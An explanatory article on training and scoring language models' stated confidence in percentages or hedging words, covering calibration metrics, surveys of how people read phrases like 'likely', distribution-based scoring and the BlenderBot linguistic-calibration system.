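# Training language models to state confidence in percentages or in words

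## Confidence fine-tuning and how stated confidence is scored

A large language model can state how likely its answer is to be right. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, one model might reply "Canberra", another "Canberra, 70%", and a third "It's likely Canberra". The first reply gives the reader no indication of how far to trust it. The "70%" in the second is numeric confidence, and the "likely" in the third is a hedge, a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is.

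Developers can train a model to state its confidence in percentages or in words, usually by supervised fine-tuning. They take an already trained model and a set of example inputs, each paired with the output they want, and adjust the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. In confidence fine-tuning, the wanted output states how likely the model's own answer is to be correct. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced the method with OpenAI's GPT-3.

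Choosing what confidence to teach a model is difficult. Each answer is either right or wrong, so trainers have to estimate the probability that it would be right. Lin and colleagues grouped arithmetic questions by type and used GPT-3's accuracy on each type as the target for every question in it. They admit that this method is crude, since "10 × 10 = 100" can get a low target because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

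Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, work question by question instead. They sample 50 answers from the model, compute the share $q$ that are correct, and set the target for each answer to

$$c^* = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)z$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. Those targets average 0.6, which is the model's success rate on the question. Wrong answers stay in the training data because the model needs examples of low confidence. For them, though, the training adjusts only the stated confidence, so that the model does not also learn to imitate the faulty reasoning.

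### Why confidence has to be taught

Even without confidence fine-tuning, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in its text. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. After pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus, these probabilities tend to be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers with a probability of 70% are correct.

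Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why pre-trained models can be well calibrated. Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that depends on how much probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. A model that puts 70% on its top answers but gets only 60% of them right could lower its penalty by moving some probability elsewhere, and a long training run should correct such an easily fixed error. To test this, the researchers sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pre-trained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. When the same models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they were no longer well calibrated.

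Most models in public use have also gone through preference tuning, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both tend to make token probabilities less well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the DPO version was markedly overconfident, while the pre-trained version and one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after post-training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 17 for Qwen2.5 14B and 24 for Gemma 3 27B.

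Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the problem to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, preference tuning can push the model's preference for it well past 70%. The same thing then happens on exam questions, where the model gives one option most of the probability whether or not it is correct. Their four models had gaps of 14 to 20 points, but they picked those models partly for their poor calibration and noted that Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests.

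The link is a tendency, and one controlled experiment complicates it. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data by supervised fine-tuning, by DPO and by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The starting model had a calibration error of 0.163. Supervised fine-tuning cut it to 0.034, DPO to 0.117 and GRPO to 0.135. Neither reward-based method raised the error, and Xie and colleagues attribute the small drops to improved accuracy while the model's inflated confidence barely changed. Because Qwen3-4B had already been through GRPO before the experiment, the result is better evidence that supervised training repairs calibration than that reward training damages it.

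Readers seldom see token probabilities. They see only the text, which often sounds more confident than it should. Wang and colleagues collected stated confidence from three off-the-shelf models and found that fewer than 5% of the values were below 0.5, and that wrong answers clustered at the same high values as correct ones. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of models working at a computer's command line, asked each model to estimate its chance of success before it began a task. Every model overestimated, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

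The gap between stated confidence and accuracy varies by task. On research-style question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, according to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that when the same model had to tell AI-generated portraits from real ones, its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Some models are underconfident instead. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this for Claude Opus 4.6 on all four kinds of question they set.

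Fine-tuning could improve stated confidence by drawing on information already in the model, because models' internal activations seem to contain better information about accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction in a model's activations tracks accuracy well, and that a different, nearly orthogonal direction tracks stated confidence.

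### Two conversions

Comparing numbers with hedges requires two conversions, and they do not treat the formats alike.

Training requires estimated probabilities to be written as text, which Lin and colleagues did with both percentages and words. For percentages, they rounded down to a whole number, so 0.614 became "61%". For words, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals and gave each a label, so 0.614 got the label for the fourth interval, 0.6 to 0.8.

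To score stated confidence, an evaluator has to convert the text back into a number. The evaluator can use "61%" directly but has to assign a value to a verbal label. Lin and colleagues used the midpoint of the label's interval, so an estimate of 0.614 is scored as 0.70 even if the model has learned its label perfectly.

Ordinary hedges such as "likely" come with no interval, so the evaluator needs a phrase table that assigns each hedge a probability or a range of probabilities. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) treats this mapping as an extra step that numeric confidence does not need. The values can come from asking people what each phrase means (a survey table) or from measuring the model's accuracy when it uses each phrase (a refitted table). Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Just Ask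 for Calibration*.

### Calibration, discrimination and the three scores

Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, as a number from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever values it uses.

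Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence and takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_b$. ECE is the average of those gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\bigr|.$$

A score of zero is perfect. The score depends partly on how the evaluator draws the bins. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Xie and colleagues use ten that hold equal numbers of answers. When models express confidence in words, each phrase can be its own bin.

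The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is again better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

The expected Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct, so a model cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

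AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence ($c^+$) than a randomly chosen wrong one ($c^-$), with ties counting one half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-).$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the confidence values matters.

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so its ECE is zero. But its correct and wrong answers all get the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. A second model with the same accuracy might state 90% on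 half its answers and 50% on the other half, and be right at those rates. Its ECE would also be zero, but its confidence would show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Stated confidence can also help rank problems by difficulty while being inaccurate as a probability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time. Its forecasts were still of some use for ranking, because it solved more of the problems it rated highly.

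| Case | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 70%, right on 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| States 90% on 50 answers (45 right) and 50% on 50 answers (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures | 0.513 | 0.351 | 0.714 |

Training can also improve calibration while making confidence worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Confidence fine-tuning lowered the ECE of Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B model from 46.9 to 25.5 (on a 100-point scale) on general reasoning questions unlike its training data, but it also lowered the AUROC from 65.7 to 61.2. In an extreme case, Xiao and colleagues trained a model on a calibration term alone, which drove it towards random guessing. Its ECE was near zero, but its accuracy on questions with four options was 25%.

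### One phrase, two scores

Suppose a model writes "likely" on 100 answers and 60 of them are correct. If the phrase table gives "likely" the value 0.70, the ECE is

$$|0.60 - 0.70| = 0.10.$$

If its value in the table is 0.60, the ECE is zero and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.24, even though the model and its output are unchanged.

A model that writes "70%" on the same 100 answers has an ECE of 0.10 if the percentage is taken as written. An evaluator could also adjust percentages after the fact, for example by counting every "70%" as 0.60. Refitting the values assigned to hedges while taking percentages as written makes a comparison unfair, because part of any advantage for words then comes from the refitting. AUROC is less affected by this problem, since a new table of values changes it only by swapping the order of two phrases or giving them the same value.

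Researchers have compared the formats to answer different questions. One is which format a model learns more easily, judged by how well its confidence holds up after training, especially on unfamiliar questions. Another is which format scores better, either against correctness or against faithfulness (how consistently the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly). When scores are compared, an effect of the number of confidence levels, meaning the distinct values or phrases a model may use, can easily be mistaken for an effect of wording. For example, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by one procedure in several formats. On mathematics, the labels low, medium and high (three levels) gave an ECE of 15.9, whole numbers from 0 to 9 (ten levels) gave 14.1, and probabilities in steps of 0.01 (101 levels) gave 8.6.

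None of the three scores can show which format serves readers better. If a refitted table assigns "likely" a value of 0.60, the measured error may be zero, but a reader who takes the word to mean 70% will still trust those answers too much.

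## What probability people and models attach to a phrase such as "likely"

People typically take "likely" to mean about 70 per cent, but individual readings vary widely. Intelligence analysts encountered this problem decades before researchers trained language models to express uncertainty, and the best-known early table matching phrases to probabilities came from the CIA.

### From Kent's table to the surveys

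Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes the misunderstanding that led him to draw up a scale matching phrases to numerical odds. In March 1951 his office reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked him what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

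Kent and a colleague first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each. They dropped that version because their evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and because readers would not recognize them from the words. They then started from the numbers and chose five levels between impossibility and certainty: "almost certainly not" (7%), "probably not" (30%), "chances about even" (50%), "probable" (75%) and "almost certain" (93%), each with a margin of between 5 and 12 points. Other phrases counted as synonyms, so "likely" had the same value as "probable". Kent gave no odds to "possible", "perhaps" and "might" because he wanted to keep them for events whose chances analysts could not estimate.

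He was proposing how analysts should write, and he never got his colleagues to agree on a fixed vocabulary. Surveys instead measure how people interpret such phrases, and two have supplied values for training models. The smaller is Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider's online survey, which he reports in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*. He asked his social media contacts to put a percentage on 17 phrases, and 123 people replied, most of them undergraduates.

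| Phrase | Kent: value (range) | Survey: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% (87–99%) | 95% (90–98%) |
| Highly likely | 93% (87–99%) | 90% (80–95%) |
| Likely | 75% (63–87%) | 70% (65–75%) |
| About even | 50% (40–60%) | 50% (50–50%) |
| Unlikely | 30% (20–40%) | 20% (10–30%) |
| Improbable | 30% (20–40%) | 10% (5–22.5%) |

The two columns agree fairly well at the top and less well lower down. Kent treated "unlikely" and "improbable" as synonyms, but their survey medians are 10 percentage points apart. He wasn't entirely consistent either, since he defined "unlikely" in a note under his table as about one chance in four. His ranges also have a gap between 12% and 20%, so a trainer who followed them strictly would have no phrase for an answer with a 15% chance of being right. Official scales differ again. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate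 Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for any probability above 66%.

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), the larger source, is a meta-analysis that pooled 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018 and calculated an average probability for each of 35 phrases. The averages were 95% for "definite", 62% for "reasonably possible", 50% for "perhaps" and 7% for "impossible". Kent had put impossibility at 0% and refused to give "perhaps" a number. The 7% may be partly an artefact of averaging, because nobody can answer below 0% and a few high answers raise the mean.

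These averages are less solid than they look. For 29 of the 35 phrases, results differed between studies by significantly more than chance would explain. Vogel and colleagues report standard errors of only about 2 to 4 points, but a standard error measures the precision of an average and is little guide to whether two people would agree.

### How far readings differ

People often disagree about what percentage "likely" means. Vogel and colleagues cite an American study in which individual readings of the word ran from 50% to 95%. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, the middle half of answers spans 10 percentage points for "likely" and 20 for "unlikely", but the other half of answers fall outside those ranges or on their edges.

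People agree more on the meaning of some phrases than others. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's CIA survey from Kent's time, found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. In medicine, the systematic review *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* found only five terms that patients and professionals interpreted reliably.

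Survey respondents also tend to give round numbers. About 86% of the answers in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey ended in 0 or 5. *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) collected judgements of 19 phrases from more than 5,000 people. Kucharski's article *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that over half the percentages were multiples of 10. One person in five rounded every answer. The gap between "likely" at 72% and "probable" at 71% in a phrase table is therefore finer than the distinctions most respondents made.

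People agree more on how to rank probability phrases than on what number each phrase means. Vogel and colleagues describe earlier research in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. They also cite evidence that each person uses such phrases fairly consistently. AUROC depends only on order, so it should change little when one reader's numbers for the phrases are replaced with another's, while ECE and the Brier score can change a good deal.

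The same reader may give a phrase different values in different sentences. Psychologists have found that people interpret a phrase partly by how probable they already believe the event is, so a "slight chance" of rain in a wet month suggests a higher number than a "slight chance" of an earthquake. The severity of the outcome matters too. People often read "possibly" as more probable when a doctor uses it about a serious illness, perhaps because they assume the doctor is softening bad news.

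About half the studies in the meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues gave people phrases in a neutral context and a third used a medical one, a mixture they list as a limitation. Their pooled table averages across contexts, so a trainer who takes a value from it gets one that isn't specific to any context.

The negative phrases "we doubt" and "unlikely" both have a value of 20% in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, with the middle half of answers between 10% and 30%, and "there's some chance" might reasonably describe the same odds. But "it's doubtful that the answer is Canberra" steers the listener away from Canberra, while "there's some chance that it's Canberra" encourages the listener to keep considering it. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen calls what phrases convey beyond a number their "surplus" meanings. A phrase table doesn't record these meanings, so a trainer could swap one phrase for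 another of equal value and still change what the reader takes away.

### Phrases as distributions

A trainer can keep some of this variation by giving each phrase a distribution over probabilities. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this and to measure calibration afterwards. Part of its evidence comes from a survey of 142 radiologists, whose answers for "possibly" varied too much for a single number to summarise them well. Of those surveyed, 17.6% chose a range of 10–25%, 16.9% chose 25–75%, 4.9% chose 0–5% and one radiologist chose 75–90%.

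A beta distribution represents each phrase as a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are chosen to match the mean and variance of the survey answers for that phrase. The mean of the distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and for a given mean the curve gets narrower as $\alpha+\beta$ grows. "Maybe" could be $\mathrm{Beta}(2,2)$, a broad hump centred on 0.5, while "exactly equal probability" would have a much narrower curve with the same centre.

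The fitted curve can be broad because each reader has only a vague idea of what the phrase means, or because readers have precise ideas that differ. Wang, Lam and colleagues mention both as reasons for using distributions, but fitting a curve to pooled answers doesn't separate them.

Ordinary ECE puts each answer in one bin. With a distribution, an answer belongs partly to many bins. Let $C_i$ be a confidence drawn at random from the curve for the phrase attached to answer $i$, and let $I_b$ be the range of values that bin $b$ covers. The answer's weight in that bin is the portion of the curve that lies inside it:

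$$w_{ib} = \Pr(C_i \in I_b).$$

Accuracy and confidence in each bin then become weighted averages:

$$\mathrm{acc}_b = \frac{\sum_i w_{ib}\,y_i}{\sum_i w_{ib}}, \qquad \mathrm{conf}_b = \frac{\sum_i w_{ib}\,\mathbb{E}[C_i \mid C_i \in I_b]}{\sum_i w_{ib}}.$$

The error is again the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the total:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{\sum_i w_{ib}}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

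These formulas reduce to the ordinary ones if every curve shrinks to a single point. Wang, Lam and colleagues use 100 bins, and the smoothing makes their calibration curves much less sensitive to the number of bins than ordinary calibration curves are.

Suppose a model attaches "maybe" to 100 answers and 50 are correct. With a single value of 0.5 for the phrase, the ECE is zero. Now use $\mathrm{Beta}(2,2)$ and, to keep the arithmetic short, two bins that meet at 0.5. Every answer puts half its weight in each bin, so accuracy is 0.5 in both. The average confidence is 0.3125 in the lower bin and 0.6875 in the upper one, so the ECE is

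$$\tfrac12\,|0.5-0.3125| + \tfrac12\,|0.5-0.6875| = 0.1875.$$

The model's answers are the same, and the centre of its phrase matches its accuracy exactly, but the error has risen from zero to almost 0.19 because the formula penalises vagueness. The penalty is defensible, since someone who reads "maybe" as 30% would be misled here, even if the average reader would not. But it means that this error is not directly comparable with the ordinary ECE of a model that writes percentages. When Wang, Lam and colleagues compare their method with ones designed for numbers, they replace each phrase with its mean and use the ordinary score.

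They also use the distributions to recommend better phrases. For each pair of phrases, they estimate how much the calibration error would change if one replaced the other. They then use an optimisation method called optimal transport to find replacements that lower the error without changing too much how often each phrase appears. A recommendation might be "change 30% of your uses of 'likely' to 'maybe'". They tested this on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, treating the more detailed CT report as the truth. Radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". For fluid in the lungs, the recommended change was to replace some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may".

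With language models, the source of the distributions made a large difference. Wang, Lam and colleagues compared distributions fitted to Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey with phrases and distributions that GPT-4o wrote. Switching from the survey's set to GPT-4o's lowered ECE on science exam questions from 0.20 to 0.11 for GPT-4o, from 0.19 to 0.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.22 to 0.13 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They conclude that it works better to let a model propose its own phrases and rely on its own sense of them.

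The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the two sets contained different phrases as well as different curves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the values. Claude and Gemini also improved with phrases that GPT-4o had written, which suggests that a model's familiarity with its own vocabulary doesn't fully explain the improvement. A lower error under GPT-4o's curves is not evidence that people read the phrases the way GPT-4o does.

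### Scoring a whole sentence

A sentence often contains more than one hedge, as in "I'm fairly sure it's probably Canberra", and a phrase table has no rule for combining them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore assign the beta distribution to the whole sentence. Its mean is how confident the sentence sounds to readers on average, and $\alpha+\beta$, which they call the concentration, shows how closely the readers agree.

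Their measure of quality is called Faithfulness Divergence. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with how consistently the model gives an answer. Yeh and colleagues mean something closer to surprise: how much a reader would have to change their mind on learning whether the answer was correct. If $S$ is the distribution before that news, the updated one is

$$S^* = \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha + y,\ \beta + 1 - y),$$

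so a correct answer adds 1 to $\alpha$ and a wrong one adds 1 to $\beta$. They measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and multiply it by the concentration:

$$\mathrm{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(S^* \,\|\, S).$$

Lower scores are better. The multiplication is needed because a single new fact hardly changes a firm belief. For example, two wrong answers might both sound 75% confident, with readers in loose agreement about the first, $\mathrm{Beta}(3,1)$, and in close agreement about the second, $\mathrm{Beta}(15,5)$. KL divergence alone is 0.30 for the first and 0.07 for the second, which would make the firmly believed error look less serious. After multiplication, the scores are 1.21 and 1.44. However closely readers agree, a wrong answer that sounds 75% confident can't score above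 1.5.

Yeh and colleagues checked the measure on four groups of real answers. Wrong answers that readers closely agreed sounded confident scored 2.93, far above the other three groups, which are harder to interpret. Correct answers with a mean confidence of 45% and moderate agreement among readers scored 0.55, slightly worse than the 0.49 for wrong answers with a mean confidence of 66% and little agreement. Yeh and colleagues consider this order right because they set out to measure surprise, but a user who mainly wants to avoid being misled might prefer the reverse order, which the Brier score gives. They describe the measure as a diagnostic and say that nobody should train a model on it alone.

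The paper's main product is a method for rewriting answers after a model has produced them. It has three steps:

1. Estimate a confidence distribution for the original answer, for example from how often the model repeats that answer across 20 samples.
2. Shift the distribution's mean towards the model's measured accuracy, using a curve fitted to 30% of the dataset.
3. Look up the five hedges whose distributions are closest to the result, and have a language model rewrite the answer with them as a guide.

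Across five models and three question sets, the rewritten answers had lower calibration error and lower Faithfulness Divergence than the originals. The largest average reductions were 59% and 66%. Giving the rewriting model the distribution without suggested hedges worked less well, so the list of hedges seems to help a model turn a number into suitable words.

Three small language models served as the readers. They scored both the hedges that went into the list and the finished answers, so part of the method's measured success comes from being tested with the same models that helped build it. Yeh and colleagues compared the three models' scores with human ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.85. However, the models' instructions included reference values from the same human rating project, so the comparison is less independent than it looks.

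### Whether models use hedges consistently

If a model always meant the same probability by "perhaps", an evaluator could measure that probability once, record it in a refitted table and use the table to translate the word from then on, even if everyone else meant something different by it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models' meanings for such words stay the same, using 13 models and 11 datasets.

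They measured the model's internal confidence in each sentence of an answer by sampling further answers to the same question and counting the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then gave each hedge a value equal to the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain it. They treated the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own. This method resembles a refitted table, but uses consistency instead of accuracy.

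Values measured on one set of questions predicted a model's internal confidence on new questions from the same dataset with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the values to a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, while Qwen3-32B's rose only from 0.11 to 0.13.

Some of the drift in a hedge's value between datasets follows the difficulty of the questions. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's value on a dataset and the model's accuracy on that dataset was above 0.6. "I think" tends to go with higher internal confidence on easy questions than on hard ones, much as people's readings of a phrase shift with base rates.

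The hedges were also bunched together. Internal confidence in individual sentences ran from about 0 to 1 on most tasks, but the average values of different hedges sat close to one another. Most models did seem to keep their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to the next, until Liu and Cohan took out the sentences with no hedge at all. The rank correlation between datasets then fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. What these models reliably signal is whether they are hedging. Which hedge they pick carries much less information. (Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, with no drop.)

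Liu and Cohan prompted existing models, so their results describe models as they are before a trainer fine-tunes them. The results are still a reason to be wary of refitting a table of phrase probabilities for every dataset. A table fitted on one kind of question may be wrong on another, and an evaluator who always refits it will never see the error.

Models could fail in this way because they estimate their own confidence poorly or because they are bad at turning numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only the second possibility. They gave each of nine models 100 predicted probabilities for an event, such as a flood or a patient's cancer, and asked it to choose one of the IPCC's seven likelihood phrases, which run from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models also had to rate how certain the prediction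 was, which depended on how tightly the 100 numbers clustered.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues score calibration from 0 to 1, using a measure unrelated to ECE. The score reflects how well a model's phrases follow the order of the underlying numbers, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same input. Qwen3-32B came second with 0.78. Because a model could get the order right and the values wrong, the researchers also compared the models' choices with published probability ranges for each phrase. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average, while seven of the other eight models were off by between 0.24 and 0.41. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so only very slightly.

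Models did much worse at describing certainty. None scored above 0.40, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and most answers were "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the numbers. The scores were low partly because of the measure used. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same answers against the variance of the predictions, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57. Giving models the summary statistics directly did not help, which suggests that they have trouble choosing the words. Unlike people, the models showed no systematic response to the severity of the outcome.

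At least one recent model can apply a standard phrase table almost perfectly when given the probability. This may not carry over to expressing its own confidence, because the model isn't given that probability.

### What a trainer has to decide

Trainers use a phrase table in reverse, to convert an estimated probability into a phrase. For an estimate of 85%, Kent's table gives "likely", whose range goes up to 87%. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, 85% is outside the middle half of answers for "likely" but inside the middle half for "highly likely". Two trainers who relied on these different sources would therefore teach their models different phrases for the same estimate.

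When people will read the answers, it seems better to take the probability for each phrase from a survey of similar people. The trainer can then keep those probabilities fixed and teach the model to use each phrase for answers that are correct about as often as readers expect. Refitting the probabilities to the model makes more sense when software will process the hedges, provided the questions stay similar.

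Single values are enough for labelling training examples, because a trainer only has to find the nearest phrase. Distributions are more useful earlier, for deciding which phrases to allow. At around 70%, for example, "likely" is safer than "probably" because the survey answers for it are closer together. None of the survey's 17 phrases has a median between 25% and 50%, a gap that matters for hard questions. British intelligence guidance partly fills this gap with "realistic possibility", which officially means 40–50%, but Kucharski's article gives little reason to expect the public to know that.

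A system could in principle use a separate table of phrases and probabilities for each reader, because individuals are fairly consistent. It could ask a reader to rate a dozen phrases and then choose its words accordingly. It would need to keep the probability separate from the wording until the final step, as Yeh and colleagues' rewriting method does. They suggest adapting the method to different audiences as future work. A model that has learned to write "likely" directly has a single table for all readers built into its weights.

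Publishing a table of the probabilities each phrase stands for takes little effort, but it may not achieve much. Fagen-Ulmschneider's page describes a study in which 23 NATO officers who knew Kent's scale did not follow it, and *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) notes that readers often ignore such guidelines. Printing the number next to the phrase works better. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people, whose readings matched the intended scale more closely when they saw a number, alone or with the phrase, than when they saw only the phrase.

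## BlenderBot: a dialogue agent whose hedging can be set

A chatbot can estimate its chance of being right in one step and choose its wording in another, so that someone can change the wording without changing the estimate. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) built an early system of this kind in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, about two years before Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence.

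They started with the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, an English-language chatbot that Facebook had trained on Reddit discussions. It often sounded confident when it was wrong. Asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, it answered "Feathers, because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material." On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 4.8% right without looking anything up, and only about 14% of its confident-sounding answers were correct.

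The accuracy is so low partly because the researchers picked the version that people found most engaging, which had to write at least 20 tokens per answer. Dropping that rule and some of the conversational training raised accuracy on a smaller set of questions only from 5.0% to 6.9%. The low accuracy affects all the results, since a chatbot that is wrong 95% of the time can hardly hedge too much.

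To measure tone, annotators sorted answers into three levels: admits not knowing, low confidence and high confidence. A classifier trained on 2,000 of these labels then labeled the much larger set of answers needed for the next steps. Annotators agreed with 90% of its "high confidence" labels, and it identified 97% of the answers they considered confident.

### How the pipeline works

The finished system handles a question in three steps:

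1. BlenderBot drafts an answer.
2. A small network, the predictor, reads BlenderBot's internal activations for the question and the draft, and outputs the probability that the draft is correct.
3. A fine-tuned copy of BlenderBot rewrites the draft in a tone that suits that probability.

Mielke and colleagues trained the predictor on BlenderBot's answers to 50,000 questions, which a program marked right or wrong by checking for the accepted answer in the text. The predictor's ECE was 0.018, but giving every answer a 5% chance of being right would also produce an ECE near zero, because only about 5% of the answers were right. Log loss, which is cross-entropy applied to right and wrong answers, is a better test. The predictor's log loss was 0.165, compared with about 0.193 for giving every answer a 4.8% chance, so its predictions carried some information about individual answers, but not much.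 It rated only 28 of almost 5,000 test answers as more likely right than wrong. It gave those 28 an average 61% chance of being right, and about half were.

The rewriting step uses control tokens, which are markers in the input that a model has learned to associate with some property of its output. The copy of BlenderBot was trained in two stages to use three of these tokens, one for each level of confidence.

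In the first stage, the researchers used the classifier to label the tone of BlenderBot's answers to 25,000 TriviaQA questions. They discarded the wrong answers, which at this level of accuracy probably left between one and two thousand examples. They then added the matching token to each remaining question and trained the model to reproduce its answer. After this training, the model could answer in the tone the token specified.

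The token often changed the answer too, because the model generated each answer from scratch. The first-stage model, when given the high-confidence token, correctly answered only 57% of the questions that the original chatbot had got right.

The second stage therefore adds the original answer to the input, along with another token that means either "same content" or "different content". Training this requires pairs of answers that match in content but may differ in tone. The researchers got these without anyone writing them, by pairing the original chatbot's answer with the first-stage model's answer to the same question. If both were correct, they labelled the pair "same", since two correct answers to a trivia question nearly always name the same thing. If only one was correct, they labelled it "different". They dropped pairs in which both were wrong, because the two answers could be wrong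 in different ways. The finished system always uses the "same" token, and with it 88% of the correct answers stayed correct under the high-confidence setting.

The tokens controlled tone almost completely. Annotators judged that 96% of answers under the high-confidence token sounded confident, and that about 99% of answers under either of the other tokens did not.

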